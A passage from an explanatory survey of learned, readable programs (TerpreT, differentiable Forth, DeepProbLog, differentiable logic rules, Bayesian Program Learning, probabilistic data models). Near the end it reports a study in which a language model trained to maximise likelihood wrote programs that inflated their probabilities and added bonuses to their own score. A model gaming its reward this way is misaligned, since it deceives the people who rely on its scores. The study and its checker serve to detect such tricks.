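| Assembly: fetch an array element | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Assembly: subtract one from each element | – | – | – | 69.4 |
| Assembly: fetch a linked-list element | – | – | – | 16.8 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and integer linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. The other three methods each had one untuned run with a four-hour limit. For gradient descent, the researchers tried 120 combinations of settings with 20 random starts each on most tasks. On the circuits, none of the 2,400 runs per task succeeded. Training five times as long produced one success in 2,400 runs for the controlled swap and three for the full adder, while Z3 solved the same two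 problems in under two seconds.

The poor results on circuits are especially hard to excuse. Each circuit has only three or four input bits, and the examples covered all eight or sixteen possible inputs, so the only difficulty was searching for a circuit that matched them.

The design of the language made a large difference too. Sketch needed an hour and a half to find the linked-list program in the Basic Block model but only 17 seconds in the Assembly model. The Assembly version is also easier to read, because the reader doesn't have to check two destinations on every line.

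These results were modest by the standards of ordinary programming. Gaunt and colleagues also tried merging two sorted lists into one, which needs about 22 lines in the Assembly model, giving roughly 10^103 possible programs. Given five examples of the memory before and after merging, no back-end solved the task in 40 hours. Merging is a routine exercise for programming students, and today's language models can write the program on request. But those models were trained on a great deal of code and usually get a description of the task, while TerpreT's back-ends started from the five examples.

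### Spare gates and leftover lines

The benchmark was somewhat unfair to gradient descent, because it gave each method only the gates, registers and lines that the shortest solution needs. This suits a constraint solver, which has more possibilities to rule out when longer programs are allowed, but gradient descent does better with more than the minimum. On a circuit that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, it succeeded from 36% of random starts with two gates and two wires, and from 60% with three of each. Its success rate on the full adder also rose as the researchers added extra gates and wires. Its expected time to a solution did not clearly increase, whereas Sketch slowed down.

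Gaunt and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on neural networks. In a space with few dimensions, a point where the gradient vanishes is often a local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. With more dimensions, the loss is more likely to still fall in some direction. Common versions of gradient descent are good at finding that direction, although progress may stall temporarily first.

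The circuits found in this way contain gates that have no effect on the output. Someone has to remove them, or the reader will waste time looking for their purpose. Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, met the same problem when they used TerpreT to learn programs that process lists. They printed the learned programs with the useless lines in grey, which a simple automatic analysis can detect. One program for finding the length of a list has a line that selects r3 if r2 is true and r3 if it is false. Once all such lines are gone, very little remains:

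```
for each element, at position i (counting from 0):
    answer = i + 1
```

This is a slightly odd way to measure a list, since it overwrites the answer at every element and keeps the last one, but it is correct and easy to explain. Deleting unused lines doesn't remove all the clutter. In a program that checks whether any element is above a limit, one line computes `acc or acc`, where `acc` is the result so far. The final answer depends on that line, so the analysis has to keep it, even though plain `acc` would give the same result.

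Feser and colleagues also found that gradient descent works much better in a language closer to those people like to use. In an assembly-like language, it never learned to find the length of a list, reverse it or sum it, in 300 runs per task. They then replaced free jumps with ready-made loops, stopped instructions from overwriting earlier results, and stored numbers, pointers and truth values separately. The success rates rose to 100% for length, 48% for reversal and 92% for summing.

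Much of the gain comes from reducing blurring. Until training has decided where a jump goes, the interpreter has to average over several possible next lines, and that uncertainty carries into every later step. Memory can blur too. If two instructions each have a 50% chance of storing a new item, the pointer to the next free cell moves by zero, one or two places with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so whatever the program stores next is spread over three cells. Fixed loops and fixed storage places prevent this. Programmers adopted similar features long ago because they make code easier to follow, so in this case a more readable language was also easier to search.

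A discrete search tool called λ² still did better than gradient descent on most tasks. In a larger test of 13 tasks, λ² solved ten, often within milliseconds. Gradient descent found a correct program for all 13 in at least one version of the language, but for some tasks only one of 300 runs succeeded. Programs that reached zero loss on the five training examples nearly always passed the 25 test cases too.

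A neural network that controls the same kind of machine directly needed much more data. On the list-length task, it needed at least 50 examples unless the researchers removed every unnecessary instruction. This supports the claim that source code helps a learner generalise, if the learner can find the code.

### After 2016

Three of TerpreT's designers soon changed direction with *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt et al., 2016), which cites the TerpreT comparison as a reason to keep discrete search and guide it with a neural network. The network takes five examples and estimates how likely each of 34 functions is to occur in the program. If the outputs are all negative, divisible by four and in decreasing order, for instance, the program may well filter out the negative numbers, multiply them by four, sort them and reverse the list. The search then tries the likely functions first. A wrong estimate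 slows the search, but it still accepts only a program that fits all the examples.

The network made the search much faster. To solve a fifth of the tasks with three-function programs, λ² needed 0.23 seconds per task with the network's help and 18.9 seconds without it. Sketch needed 2.1 seconds with help and more than 1,000 without. The network had also learned from a large number of generated programs, whereas TerpreT's gradient descent started from scratch on every new problem. The search handled only complete, definite programs, so there was no mixture to discretise at the end. Language models later made it practical for a network to write the entire program, but when Balog and colleagues tried this, their network was competitive with the other methods only for programs of one or two functions.

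Researchers still use gradient search over whole programs. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) let their system invent its own instructions. A program is a sequence of numbered tokens, which a neural network carries out one at a time. For each new task, the system starts from many different guesses and slowly sharpens the mixture, which makes it less likely to get stuck. After training on examples that shift a sequence by one to five places, it handled shifts of six to ten places with 99% accuracy, compared with zero without the gradient search.

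The learned programs look a little like code. Token 231 shifts the sequence by one place and token 476 by two, and the program for eight places contains 231 four times and 476 twice, which adds up to eight. But the meaning of token 231 lies in the weights of the network that executes it, so the researchers had to infer it from which programs used it. The system also runs the final mixture of tokens without converting it to discrete ones, because Macfarlane and colleagues wanted to avoid a mismatch between what they had optimised and what they ran. Their caution is understandable, since transformers designed for conversion into Python also lost accuracy at discretisation in experiments in 2026. As a result, though, the printed sequence is only a close description of the program that runs.

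TerpreT's relaxation has the same weakness, since it is readable only when every choice puts all its weight on one option. The parity chain shows that training can get stuck between such settings, at what Gaunt and colleagues called an "uninterpretable local optimum". This failure is at least easy to notice, because the loss stays above zero and training produces no program that someone might mistake for a correct one.

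The problem doesn't arise for numbers that can vary smoothly. A formula with 0.37 in it is as readable as one with 0.4, so gradient descent can adjust the number and still leave a proper program at every step. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) divides the work this way. A language model proposes programs in Scheme, an established programming language, and gradient descent tunes only their numeric constants. In one test, the data came from simulated batteries whose capacity followed the lower of two curves, so it bent suddenly. The search began with a smooth curve that can't bend like this. It tried 600 programs in three runs, and two of the runs found the true formula, apart from the names of its constants. The best program's error on later battery cycles was 0.011, compared with 0.030 for the smooth curve.

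The constants still need careful tuning before anyone compares programs. In a similar search on influenza data, one evolved program appeared to beat a human-written model, but the advantage vanished after 300 tuning steps instead of 60. Gradient descent can't tune some constants at all. If a number appears only in a test such as `x < 0.4`, changing it slightly almost never alters which branch runs, so the gradient is zero. Sheneman confirmed in an experiment that gradient descent could not learn such a constant.

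## Differentiable Forth and differentiable logic programs

Gradient descent often gets stuck when it has to find a whole program, but a person can narrow the search. They can write most of the program by hand and train only the missing parts, or list complete, readable rules in advance and use training to select among them. Either way, some of the trained system remains readable. How much that helps a reader depends on which parts were learned in training and which a programmer wrote.

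### A sorting program with a hole in it

Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, worked with Forth, an established language whose commands mostly act on a stack of values. For example, DUP copies the top value and SWAP exchanges the top two. The programmer writes a sketch, which is an ordinary Forth program with slots in curly brackets wherever training should fill something in. This is bubble sort with one slot, with everything outside the slot put into English:

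```
BUBBLE, with n comparisons left:
  if n is above 0:
    { observe D0 D-1 -> choose NOP SWAP }
    move the top value to a second stack
    BUBBLE, with n - 1 comparisons left
    move the value back

SORT a list of k values:
  repeat k - 1 times:
    BUBBLE, with k - 1 comparisons left
```

Each call from SORT makes one pass through the list. The slot reads the top two values, D0 and D-1, and either leaves them alone (NOP) or swaps them. In a finished program, that line would be `OVER OVER < IF SWAP THEN`, so training only has to learn when to swap.

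Each slot is a small neural network that outputs a weight for every option, and the interpreter mixes the resulting stacks in those proportions. If 4 is on top of 9 and SWAP has a weight of 0.7, the top position holds 70% of a 9 and 30% of a 4. Bošnjak and colleagues rounded the memory to definite values for testing.

After training on 256 lists of two or three digits, the program sorted lists of 64 digits without a mistake. An ordinary network that maps one sequence to another got at most 16% of the positions right. When the sketch was trained on lists of four digits instead, its accuracy at length 64 fell to 21%. Sorting four digits takes 120 machine steps, and training became unstable when gradients had to pass back through so many. A looser sketch, in which the network also had to learn how to rearrange three values, fell to 8%.

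For addition, the handwritten part of the sketch goes through the columns until no digits are left. One slot picks the carry and another picks the digit to write down, each based on the two digits in the column and the previous carry. After training on one-digit sums, this sketch added 32-digit numbers perfectly. A version in which one network wrote both values directly got 99.5% of the digits right, and reached 100% only when its training included two-digit sums.

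A reader can follow all of this program except the inside of the slots, but the slots are easy to check. Two digits and a carry have only 200 combinations, so anyone can run the trained slots on all of them and print the answers as a table, though any programmer could have written that table by hand. If the table is correct, the handwritten code around the slots makes the program correct for numbers of any length, much as in the proofs that Cai and colleagues gave for recursive networks.

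Bošnjak and colleagues' last task left more for the system to learn. In a typical question, a florist starts with 50 roses, sells 15 and picks 21 more. The sketch has four slots, which set the order of the numbers, the first operation, whether to swap its result with the remaining number, and the second operation. An LSTM reads the question and controls all four. The system got 96.0% of 200 test questions right. A network that wrote out an equation for a calculator got 95.0%, a difference of two questions, and reached 98.5% with extra training data. A person could recover something like (50 - 15) + 21 by looking up the option with the most weight in each slot. But the reason "sells" led to a minus sign is somewhere in the LSTM, and a table of 200 cases would not show whether it treats every such word correctly.

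*Synthesized Differentiable Programs* describes the reverse order, in which software first finds a complete program, then compiles it into network weights and tunes them. The source code describes the network exactly before tuning but may not do so afterwards.

### A network that reads digits and a program that adds them

In differentiable Forth, a person wrote the procedure for addition and training supplied the sums of single digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, wrote down all of the arithmetic and left only the recognition of handwritten digits to training. Their language extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The whole addition program is one rule:

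```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". X and Y are images, and Z is the sum of the digits they show. `digit` is a neural network that takes one image and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. For the second image, it gives 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 3. The rule then leads to four cases:

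| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Two of the cases add up to 8, so its probability is 0.56.

The training examples give only the sum. If the correct sum is 8, increasing the probability that the first digit is 3 raises the probability of the correct sum in proportion to 0.6, the probability that the second digit is 5. Increasing the probability that the first digit is 5 raises it in proportion to only 0.4, the probability that the second digit is 3. The network's probabilities for each image must add up to 1, so training moves some probability from 5 to 3 for the first image, and from 3 to 5 for the second. After thousands of pairs, the network recognises single digits without having been given labels for them.

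The written rule also makes learning easier. According to *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a network that goes straight from two images to a sum must handle 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to distinguish ten digits. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate, though the gap was not huge with 30,000 training pairs. It also works on longer numbers without further training, because only the written rule has to change.

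*Scallop* (2023) presents a related language based on Datalog, a simpler logic language with roots in databases, and applies it to eight problems involving images, video, text and planning. Scallop's users can choose how the system combines probabilities. The calculation above is exact, but exact calculations soon require a lot of computation, since even two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible readings. If the system keeps only the most likely explanation, the probability of 8 drops to 0.48. If it takes the smaller of two probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the larger instead of adding them, the result is 0.6. The program is the same in all three cases, so a reader needs to know the setting as well as the code to reproduce the number.

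The network itself is still not readable. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logic and the network each treat the other "as a black box". A reader can see why a 3 and a 5 make 8, but not why the network classified a smudged 8 as a 3. Such an error is easy to locate, because the program shows which digits the network output and a person can compare them with the images. People without medical training would find this comparison harder with medical scans.

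Some of what DeepProbLog learns is readable. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or either coin shows heads. From pictures of the coins and a record of wins and losses, the system learns to recognise heads and estimates the share of red balls. That share appears in the program as a single number, and its meaning is obvious from its position.

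Digit addition is still a standard test. *DeepProofLog* (2025) makes it faster for long numbers by working column by column and tracking the probability of a carry. The column rules are again written by hand, and the digits still go through LeNet, a small standard image network that isn't meant to be readable.

### Learning the rules themselves

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, wanted training to produce the rules as well. They started from inductive logic programming, in which software takes background facts and examples of true and false statements, and looks for rules from which all the true statements follow and none of the false ones. To learn what an even number is, their system received the facts that 0 is zero and that 1 comes after 0, 2 after 1, and so on up to 10. The true examples were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the false ones were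 the odd numbers in between.

A person also has to supply a template that sets how many helper predicates the system may invent, how many arguments each one takes and how many extra variables a rule may use. Software then lists every rule that fits the template. Each rule has two conditions, and each predicate gets two rules. In one very small problem, with one known relation and one to define, there are 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, which makes 464 pairs. Each pair has a weight, and training changes only these weights.

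To find out what follows from a weighted mixture of rules, the system gives every statement a value between 0 and 1 and updates the values in several rounds. In each round it applies all the pairs of rules, multiplying the values of a rule's two conditions, and averages the results by weight. It then combines the average with the value from the previous round:

`new = old + derived - old * derived`

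Suppose the correct pair of rules for "even" has a weight of 0.7, the correct definition of a helper meaning "two more than" has 0.6, and the other candidates contribute nothing. After one round, "0 is even" has the value 0.7 and "2 is two more than 0" has 0.6. In the second round, "2 is even" gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294, and later rounds reach 4, 6 and so on. But the second round also derives "0 is even" again, which raises its value to 0.7 + 0.7 - 0.49 = 0.91 without any new evidence. The values are therefore hard to interpret until the correct rules have all the weight.

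After training, the software prints every rule with a weight above 0.1. This is one of the programs it found, where `target` is the predicate it had to learn:

```
target(X) :- zero(X)
target(X) :- target(Y), pred(Y, X)
pred(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

A number is even if it is zero or two more than an even number. The system invented `pred` to represent "two more than", which it had not been given, and readers have to work out what the name stands for.

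This result depended heavily on the template. In another version of the task, the helper could take only one argument, and it became "odd", with even and odd numbers defined in terms of each other. All 200 training runs of that version succeeded, compared with 48.5% of the runs that needed "two more than". Evans and Grefenstette called the need for templates the key weakness of such systems, including their own. They used a cluster of computers to search the possible templates automatically, which worked but took an enormous amount of computation.

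The differentiable system found a correct program for each of 20 small tasks in at least some runs. Metagol, a conventional system, solved 17 and ran out of time on the other three. The differentiable system's rules cannot mention particular numbers, so it cannot memorise that 6 is even. It learned which numbers are divisible by three from just the numbers 0 to 6. Only 10% of the runs on this task succeeded, but the successful program works for numbers of any size. A low success rate matters less here than it might elsewhere, because one can run the training many times and keep the program with the lowest error on the training examples.

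Conventional systems have more trouble with wrong data because they look for rules that agree with every example, so a single wrong label can rule out the intended program. Gradient descent only reduces the total error. Evans and Grefenstette deliberately mislabelled some examples in six tasks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the mean squared test error stayed at zero to three decimals in all six. With 10% wrong, it was still zero in four tasks, 0.005 in the fifth and 0.065 in the sixth. At 20%, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. These figures are for the weighted mixture of rules, not the printed program. With noisy data, the weight may be spread over several rules, and the printed program can then behave differently from the system that was tested.

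Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, evaluated the rules themselves. Their system, which has no rule templates, recovered correct rules from moderately mislabelled data much more reliably than earlier differentiable systems. It combines the values of conditions using a smooth approximation of the minimum instead of multiplying them. When Evans and Grefenstette tried the plain minimum, their success rate on the "two more than" task fell from 48.5% to 28%. They had expected this, because the minimum passes a training signal to only one of the two conditions.

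Memory use limited the size of their system. The system stores a value for every possible statement under every pair of rules, and checking a rule with one extra variable means trying every object as that variable's value. By their formulas, the problem with 464 pairs needs about 276,000 stored numbers when there are four objects. With 100 objects it would need about 2.8 billion, though the correct program would still be two lines long. Evans and Grefenstette therefore limited predicates to two arguments and left out the larger standard datasets. They had first tried a design that used less memory, with a weight for each single rule, but it got stuck on the harder tasks.

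They also connected the system to images of digits, and one of these experiments shows why grounding matters. The system had to learn both a rule for "comes just before" and which symbol to assign to each image. It assigned 9 to images of 0, 8 to images of 1, and so on down. With the digits reversed, it could use the built-in relation for "comes just after". The answers were right, but anyone who read the rule and assumed that the symbols matched the images would have understood the opposite of what the system did. DeepProbLog's addition task prevents this reversal, because two images of the same digit n must add up to 2n, so the network must read each of them as n.

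### Circuits with a proved formula

On similar family and graph problems, Hara and Watanabe extracted the formulas for their proofs from trained networks rather than choosing them from a list of rules. Their networks, which they call circuits, have up to 12 hidden units and switches that turn connections on or off. People supply operations for "there is at least one", "all", counting and chaining two relations together, and training determines how the network uses them.

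The extraction software calculates bounds on every value in a circuit. For a circuit that recognises whether a person has a father, it does this once for the case with a father and once for the case without. In one trained circuit, the final value is between -8.4355 and -8.4354 without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 with one. A negative value means "no", so the circuit computes "there is a y who is the father of x". This holds for families of any size, because the operation that looks for a father gives the same value whether it searches ten people or a million. A reader who trusts the proof can read this formula instead of tracing the circuit's 55 active connections.

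Once a circuit has passed, later circuits can use it as a building block. A circuit for deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another in at most six steps was given two earlier circuits, one for two steps and one for four. Hara and Watanabe had in mind a formula that goes four steps and then two, but the circuit learned to go two and then four, which the software proved equivalent.

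There were 14 such tasks, with ten attempts at each. On the ten main tasks, 74 of 100 attempts succeeded, as did 22 of 40 on the four auxiliary tasks that supplied building blocks. Every task had at least one success, but "sister", "brother" and the more complicated tasks that built on the auxiliary circuits were difficult. Four attempts succeeded at "uncle", and two each at "maternal great-uncle" and six-step reachability. Despite the few successes at six-step reachability, the circuits answered 97.56% of its test questions correctly. However, in the largest test graphs every point could be reached from every other, so a circuit that always answered "yes" would have got every question about those graphs right.

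The formulas also exposed errors that testing had missed. Two circuits were supposed to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows, and both answered every validation and test question correctly. But their formulas contained an extra condition, that at least one point in the graph must not be red. Each point in the random graphs was red with probability one in four, so even a graph of ten points would be entirely red only about once in a million. Hara and Watanabe could use the formulas to draw an all-red graph on which each circuit fails.

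An exact formula can still be unreadable. All ten circuits for "is next to a red point" were correct, but the formulas first extracted from them ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters, with a median of 3,292. Automatic simplification reduced all ten to the same 34-character formula. For six-step reachability, the extracted formula had 136 characters when it referred to the earlier circuits by name. Writing out their definitions expanded it to 14,809 characters, and further simplification reduced it to 732. Hara and Watanabe did not test whether people understand any of these versions.

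The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover the rounding errors of an ordinary computer. The checker also can't always determine whether a circuit is correct. Of the 44 unsuccessful attempts, 18 ended with a provably wrong circuit and 26 with a circuit whose formula the checker could not handle. At least one of those 26 was correct. People also decided which earlier circuits each task could use.

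The checker needs the correct formula from the start, so its users could run that formula instead, which Hara and Watanabe acknowledge would be a practical alternative. In a smaller experiment, they tried checkers given less information. One task was to reverse the arrows in a graph, and another was to make every arrow point both ways. One checker tested only general properties, such as whether adding an arrow could ever remove one from the answer. When it also fed the violations it found back into training, it accepted all ten circuits for each task, but four of the circuits for reversing arrows and eight of those for two-way arrows were wrong. Another checker compared each circuit with the right answers on eight small graphs. It accepted ten circuits for reversing arrows, two of which were wrong, and seven for two-way arrows, all correct.

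## Probabilistic programs for handwriting and for tables of data

Logical rules like those for even numbers are either right or wrong, but much of what people want to learn from data remains uncertain. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices as it runs, so a few lines can define a probability model. Given observed results, software can infer which choices probably led to them. DeepProbLog does this with logical rules. Other systems learn programs that describe how a person draws a letter, how a table of data came about or what will happen next in a video game.

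### A coin and a program

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with equal odds, and that it has just landed heads three times:

```
biased = flip(0.5)
chance = 0.9 if biased else 0.5
observe 3 heads in 3 tosses, each with probability chance
return biased
```

The biased coin lands heads three times in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the fair one with probability 0.125. The coin is therefore biased with probability 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85.

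The four lines are the model. The calculation that leads to 0.85 is called inference, and it doesn't appear in the program. One simple method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times and throws away every run that doesn't produce three heads. Out of 1,000 runs, about 365 with the biased coin and 62 with the fair one would remain, which again gives a probability of about 0.85 that the coin is biased. This method is easy to follow, but with 30 heads in a row it would throw away about 98% of the runs. Larger models need more efficient methods, which often search by making random changes to one possible explanation to reach another. A reader may understand every line of the model without being able to predict its conclusion or tell whether the search missed a better explanation.

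### Characters as drawing instructions

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used such programs to learn handwritten characters from a single image each. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as instructions for drawing it. Roughly, a capital T might look like this:

```
stroke 1: move right, starting anywhere
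stroke 2: move down, starting partway along stroke 1
```

Each stroke consists of one or more sub-strokes, which are short movements separated by brief pauses of the pen. To generate a new character, the model randomly picks the number of strokes and sub-strokes, then picks each sub-stroke from a library of basic movements, with probabilities that depend on the previous sub-stroke. A stroke can start independently of earlier strokes, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along one of them. Each time the model draws the character, it slightly varies the pen's movements, shifts and rescales the whole drawing, and puts ink on the page, so two examples of the same character share their instructions but look slightly different.

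Going from an image back to a program is much harder, because the ink doesn't show where the pen started or which stroke came first. BPL quickly proposes many ways of splitting the image into strokes, improves the most promising ones and keeps the best few. To judge whether another image shows the same character, it refits each of these programs to that image and scores the result. In one example, the matching image scored -646 and two others scored -1,276 and -1,794. These are log probabilities, so the differences are enormous. A person can follow the winning program stroke by stroke, but would find it much harder to follow the search that found it.

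Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. BPL learned its library of movements and its probabilities from 30 alphabets. It was then given one example of a character from a new alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The table gives error rates in per cent. *The Omniglot challenge*, a review by the same researchers (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), is the source for the later neural networks. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different set of five alphabets.

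| | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets, artificially enlarged | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | | |
| BPL | 3.3 | | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5 | | 24.0 and 22.3 |
| Siamese network (2015) | | 8.0 | |
| Recursive cortical network (2017) | 7.3 | | |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7 | 6.0 | 30.8 and 29.3 |
| Attentive recurrent comparator (2017) | | 1.5 | |
| Variational homoencoder (2018) | 18.7 | | |

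The people worked quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably get their error rate below 4.5%. Only one network beat BPL, and its training data included stretched and distorted images, as well as rotated copies that counted as new characters. Many papers reported lower error rates for networks than the table does, but they used an easier test with characters from different alphabets. The prototypical network had an error rate of only 4.0% on that test. In 2021, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* still described BPL as the best earlier model on the original test without enlarged training data.

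The comparison was slightly uneven because BPL learned from both images and recordings of pen movements, while the networks learned only from images. BPL's designers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they removed part of what it had learned from the other alphabets.

BPL can also draw. Lake and colleagues showed judges two sets of drawings of a new character, one by people and one by BPL, and asked which came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. They were right 49% of the time when people and BPL invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet. When they watched films of the drawing process, they were right 59% of the time. This rose to 71% when the order and direction of the strokes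 were randomised, so the programs captured a good deal of how people move a pen. The judges saw only drawings and were not asked to read the programs.

A BPL program is readable mainly because Lake and colleagues chose the strokes, sub-strokes and four kinds of starting point. They acknowledged that this causal structure was "prewired". The model learned the movements in its library during training. These movements have no names, but anyone can see what they are by drawing them.

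These choices also limited what BPL could learn. It did not represent parallelism or symmetry. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, add that BPL treats strokes as largely independent, so the characters it generates from scratch are simpler than real ones. They kept the outline of the program, which draws one stroke at a time and after each stroke either continues or stops, but used neural networks to determine where each stroke starts, what path it takes and when the character is finished. This allows for more realistic characters, but a reader can no longer find an instruction such as "start partway along stroke 1", because the relations between strokes are now in the networks' weights.

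Later systems needed less prior information. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes a stroke model that was learned from images alone and matched the best results on some Omniglot tasks. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a method that uses no other alphabets. It generated convincing characters but fell short of BPL in some respects.

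### Programs that answer questions about data

People who analyze tables and time series often care less about predictions than about patterns in the data, such as a trend or a link between two columns. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) presents two small languages designed so that a reader can find such patterns in the text of a learned program.

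The language for time series has five building blocks, which include a straight-line trend (LIN), a repeating pattern (PER), a constant (C) and random noise (WN). Programs can add them, multiply them or switch from one to another at some date. This is the outline of one program the system found for airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960, with its fitted numbers left out:

`(WN + C) * (PER + LIN + LIN) + WN`

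Someone who knows the building blocks can see the trend and the seasonal pattern at once, but understanding the details takes more expertise. The program describes how strongly the passenger numbers at any two dates vary together, rather than the numbers themselves. In the full program, the first trend is LIN(1.2), where 1.2 is the point at which a line crosses zero, not its slope. Multiplying noise by a trend makes the noise larger further from the point where the trend crosses zero.

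The system starts with a random program, repeatedly replaces a random part of it, and accepts or rejects each change depending on how well the new program fits the data. Saad and colleagues proved that, with enough steps, the system samples programs in proportion to their probability given the data. The system's starting assumptions favour short programs. Each part has a 70% chance of being a single building block, so before the system has seen any data, programs average 1.75 blocks, not counting the noise term that every program gets.

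The result is a collection of programs, 60 in the airline example. Nobody has to read them all, because a few lines of code can count how many contain a given building block:

`P(property) = number of programs with the property / number of programs`

A linear trend and a repeating pattern each appeared in 95% of the programs for the airline data, while a sudden change appeared in only 22%. Applying a 50% cut-off to such percentages correctly identified whether each kind of structure was present in five real series and one flat series.

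The language for tables sorts columns into blocks. Columns in the same block are related, and columns in different blocks are independent. This is a program for a table with three columns and ten rows:

```
block (column 1)
  6 rows: column 1 normal(0.6, 2.1)
  4 rows: column 1 normal(0.3, 1.7)
block (columns 2 and 3)
  2 rows: column 2 normal(7.6, 1.9),  column 3 poisson(12)
  3 rows: column 2 normal(1.1, 0.5),  column 3 poisson(1)
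  5 rows: column 2 normal(-0.6, 2.9), column 3 poisson(4)
```

The first number in each distribution is its average. If a new row has an 8 in column 3, the probability that it belongs to the group with averages of 7.6 and 12 rises from 0.20 to 0.47. The expected value of column 2 therefore rises from about 1.6 to 3.2, while the expected value of column 1 doesn't change.

Saad and colleagues counted two columns as related if at least 80% of the programs put them in the same block. On 16 pairs of columns from real data, this method was right 14 times. Ordinary correlation was right 8 times because it missed every relationship that was not a simple rise or fall. The method missed two real relationships, which appeared in 66% and 77% of the programs. The 50% cut-off used for the time series would have given the right answer for all 16 pairs.

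The programs also made the best forecasts for five of seven time series when compared with five standard statistical methods. But for wheat prices, their error was 50% larger than that of a straight line. Saad and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with those of a neural network, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using readable programs. Computing time was a clearer drawback. Forecasts for series with 150 to 180 observations stopped improving after about ten seconds, but with 1,000 observations they were still improving at the time limit.

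In this case the text is legible almost entirely because of the designers' choices. Saad and colleagues defined a block to mean that the columns in it are related, so a reader can easily tell from the text whether two columns are related. But a block doesn't show what the relationship is, and the groups of rows have no names, so someone who knows the subject has to work out what the rows in each group have in common.

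### Models written on demand

A language model can write a probabilistic program about almost any subject, in a general-purpose language and with names that people understand. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 short stories about sports matches. The model translated the facts and questions into code, described in English what else might matter, listed what depended on what, and then wrote a program in WebPPL, a probabilistic language. The researchers used rejection sampling on the program to answer the questions, such as how strong an athlete was or who would win the next match.

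In the hardest version, other people had added comments to the stories, for example that a tug-of-war player had just taken an energy drink. The program for that story contains this line:

`took_energy_drink({athlete}) ? pulling_strength * 1.3 : pulling_strength`

Anyone who has read a little code can see that the drink adds 30% to the player's strength. They can also object to the number, which came from the language model and not from any data.

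Wong and colleagues compared the answers with those of 178 people in three experiments. The programs generally matched people's judgements better than Llama did when it answered directly or reasoned in words first. The gap was largest for the stories with added comments, while the two approaches did about equally well for biathlon. Llama on its own tended to give too much weight to surprising events, such as a fast athlete losing once. The researchers expected newer reasoning models to do better, both when answering alone and when writing the programs.

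Reading the code revealed errors that the scores would not have explained. Some programs didn't average the rowers' speeds, although the English description told them to. Others didn't carry a pulled shoulder over to later matches until the researchers supplied functions for the order of events. In another program, `inexperienced_canoe_racer` is true only of athletes with low strength and low effort, so a strong newcomer is impossible. A reader of the name alone would miss this, yet sceptics argue that without such names these models are no more interpretable than neural networks. The researchers had some control over the vocabulary, though less than Saad and colleagues, because they gave Llama example programs for other sports. Llama borrowed heavily from these examples and had trouble producing new kinds of building blocks.

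By 2026, language models were writing and improving full statistical models in established languages, as in *AutoStan* (2026) and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). But *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) showed that when training rewards a language model for programs that give the data a high probability, the model can write programs that inflate that probability. The coin program, for example, gives three heads a probability of 0.427, averaged over the two kinds of coin. A program that doubled every probability would report 0.854, but the probabilities of the eight possible sequences of heads and tails would then add up to 2 instead of 1.

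Their training data were also sets of three yes-or-no results. In both training runs, the language model found tricks of this kind within the first few steps. Some programs added a bonus to their own score with a command that the instructions listed as allowed. This line appears in the code, so software can look for it without running the program. The researchers' checker rejected all 20 examples of such tricks they tested and accepted a program that used none.

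### Worlds made of small programs

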